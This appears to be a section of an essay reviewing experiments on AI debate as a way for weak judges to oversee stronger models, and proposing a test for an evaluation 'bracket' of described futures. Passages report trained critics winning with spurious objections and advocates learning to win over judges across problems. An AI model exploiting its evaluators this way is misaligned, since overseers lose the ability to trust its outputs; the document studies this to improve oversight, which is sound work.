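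Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. A solver trained on the true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while a solver trained on the judge's approval showed a smaller gap in reward. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses stay the same across problems while the mathematics changes. If evaluators are like this judge, an advocate that learns to win them over on a few futures will be able to do so on many others.

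### One critique against a full debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well a weak judge can label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong, and which parts of a debate help. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and did not train any debaters. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so there was no hidden text for a debater to reveal.

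A model called the proposer wrote an answer. In consultancy, it then defended that answer in two speeches. In debate, a critic first read the answer and said whether it agreed, and then both sides made two speeches. Both procedures also had short versions without these speeches, where the judge saw only the answer in consultancy, or the answer and the critic's opening in debate.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for right answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

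| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic's opening to the bare answer | Gain from full debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | +2.3 | −0.2 |

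Debate helped in the first three pairs and had no detectable effect in the last two. In the three where it helped, the later speeches made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the largest Qwen debaters, the judge's score was 0.846 after the critic's opening alone and 0.833 after the full debate.

This is encouraging for the lower end of a bracket. The critic's opening responded to the answer itself, before the proposer had defended it, just as the critic in a bracket responds to the future and not to the advocate's account. In the same three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and hardly changed the share of right answers the judge rejected. So a single critique improved soundness with little loss of completeness.

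### When a critique is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at spotting wrong answers than the judge is when shown only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic claims. Both conditions held in the pairs where debate worked. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it.

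In samples of correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases when there was no critic, but in only 16% after a critique and 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 61% to 67% with no critic, 25% after a critique and 53% after a full debate. A full debate may therefore have encouraged weak judges to check more than a critique alone did, which would be a modest benefit of replies. However, the samples were small, with a margin of error of more than ten points, and the extra checking did not improve the judges' verdicts.

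The size of debate's advantage also depends on how well the judge does without debate. On the programming problems with the largest Qwen debaters, simpler instructions to the judge cut the advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with a bigger model cut it to 3.3, and making both changes left 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores after a debate barely changed, but the better judge and instructions raised scores after consultancy to almost the same level.

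Adding a second consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants who each wrote and defended their own answer. They also call this double consultancy, but it differs from the version in Arnesen's experiment. With the larger judge, the score was about the same as with one consultant, and with the smaller judge it fell by 5.6 points.

The two conditions are a plausible pattern, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Operators could still test for both conditions before using a bracket. Using descriptions with known faults, they could compare how many faults the critic and the unaided evaluator each find, then see whether the evaluator checks the critic's claims. The second test is harder to pass with futures than with programs, because the evaluator can trace a program line by line but cannot inspect a future without access to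 the forecast or simulation behind it.

### Two further experiments on critics

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated the effect of training, without doing any, by using best-of-N optimisation, in which a model writes several versions of a speech and keeps the one that scores highest. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against copies of itself added little. This fits the pattern in which most of the benefit comes from having a critique at all.

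Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, did train their debaters, using a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters and a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit. The model could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words.

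Kenton's team found that a critic reduces exploitation of the judge, but Wells's team found that exploitation grew worse. The experiments used different models, problems and training methods, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The worry for a bracket is that a system could seem to improve while its critic becomes less honest, and that only someone with the right answers would notice.

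### Human and AI judges

In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, non-experts became more accurate after reading a debate. Accuracy in a group who read only a single consultant's case went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. This comparison supports hearing two sides. But each debater had three turns of up to 100 words in every debate, so the experiment can't show how much the replies helped.

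The comparison between the groups is also weaker than it looks. People in the debate group started with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was about nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but with only about 90 and 80 people in the groups, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

AI judges did not consistently benefit from reading the debates. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so a debate could add little information and could still mislead them. Operators should therefore not assume that results from testing a bracket on AI evaluators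 apply to people, or the reverse.

Human judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of people were right after reading a debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 (28% of the sample). This gives some support to a procedure that may answer "undecided", but with that threshold it would have left nearly three quarters of the cases open, and a quarter of its verdicts would still have been wrong.

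Carro and colleagues also tested several ways of combining judgments. When people voted independently after the debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and it reached 65.3% when more confident people's votes had more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. When groups of identical AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority often gave way even when they were right. If several evaluators read each account in a bracket, it therefore seems better to combine their scores than to let them discuss the future first.

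### Distance from a described future

All of these experiments used tasks with an answer key, which accounts of a future don't have. An answer key can also be wrong, and an opponent can take advantage of that. Elasky and colleagues found possible faults in the instructions or tests of 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. If a test is faulty, a critic could truthfully warn that a good program would fail it.

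The experiments also put the judge at two kinds of disadvantage. In the story experiments, the judge lacked the text, so a single good quotation could settle the question. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the judge could see everything but reasoned less well than the debaters. Someone judging a described future has both problems, because they see only what the accounts include and may not be able to work out the consequences. Replies added little in either kind of experiment, except when Kenton's team weakened the judge. A person with ten minutes to assess an entire city may be more like that weakened judge than the standard one.

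Another difference is that in most of these debates one side was defending something false, so a rebuttal could help by exposing the falsehood. Both accounts in a bracket are true, so a reply would have to correct a misleading impression instead. The story experiments come closest to this, because a debater for the wrong answer could quote genuine passages out of context. But debaters could also make false claims in their own words, so the results don't isolate the effect of selective quotation.

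Finally, the experimenters measured whether judges gave the right answer, whereas a bracket measures approval, which depends partly on how generous the evaluator is overall. None of these experiments recorded both a lower and an upper approval score for the same future, so they can't show whether a reply would raise *L*, lower *U* or make the verdict more reliable.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use 200 simulated cities, each with a record too long to read in an afternoon. Researchers would plant a serious flaw in half of them, such as a water supply that runs out after thirty years. An advocate and a critic, both trained on evaluators' reactions, would write truthful accounts of each city from its record. Evaluators would then give approval scores from 0 to 100 under one of four conditions.

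| Condition | What each side writes | How evaluators read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | One account | Separately |
| Joint reading | One account | Together |
| Extra text | Two accounts, the second without seeing the opponent's first | Together |
| Reply | Two accounts, the second after seeing the opponent's first | Together |

The comparison between the last two conditions matters most because both give the evaluator the same amount of text, so any difference must come from the chance to respond. Without the "extra text" condition, an apparent benefit from replies could be due to longer accounts.

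The planted flaws would provide a partial answer key, since evaluators should not approve a city whose water will run out. For the other cities, a panel could study the full record for a week and give its own scores. These scores would not settle how good a city is, but they would show whether replies bring a quick reader's judgment closer to a well-informed reader's. The panel would also need to find every important fact, which is a reason to let its members search the record with software.

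The test would not need to be very large. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of the flawed cities in one condition and 10% in another. If the readings are independent, about 200 readings of flawed cities in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 flawed cities, that is two readers per city in each condition. The bracket condition would need four readers per city, two for the critic's account and two for the advocate's.

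The researchers should also vary how much time the evaluators have. Kenton and colleagues found that the rebuttal helped only when the judge could hardly work out the answer itself, so a trial with only careful readers might miss the benefit.
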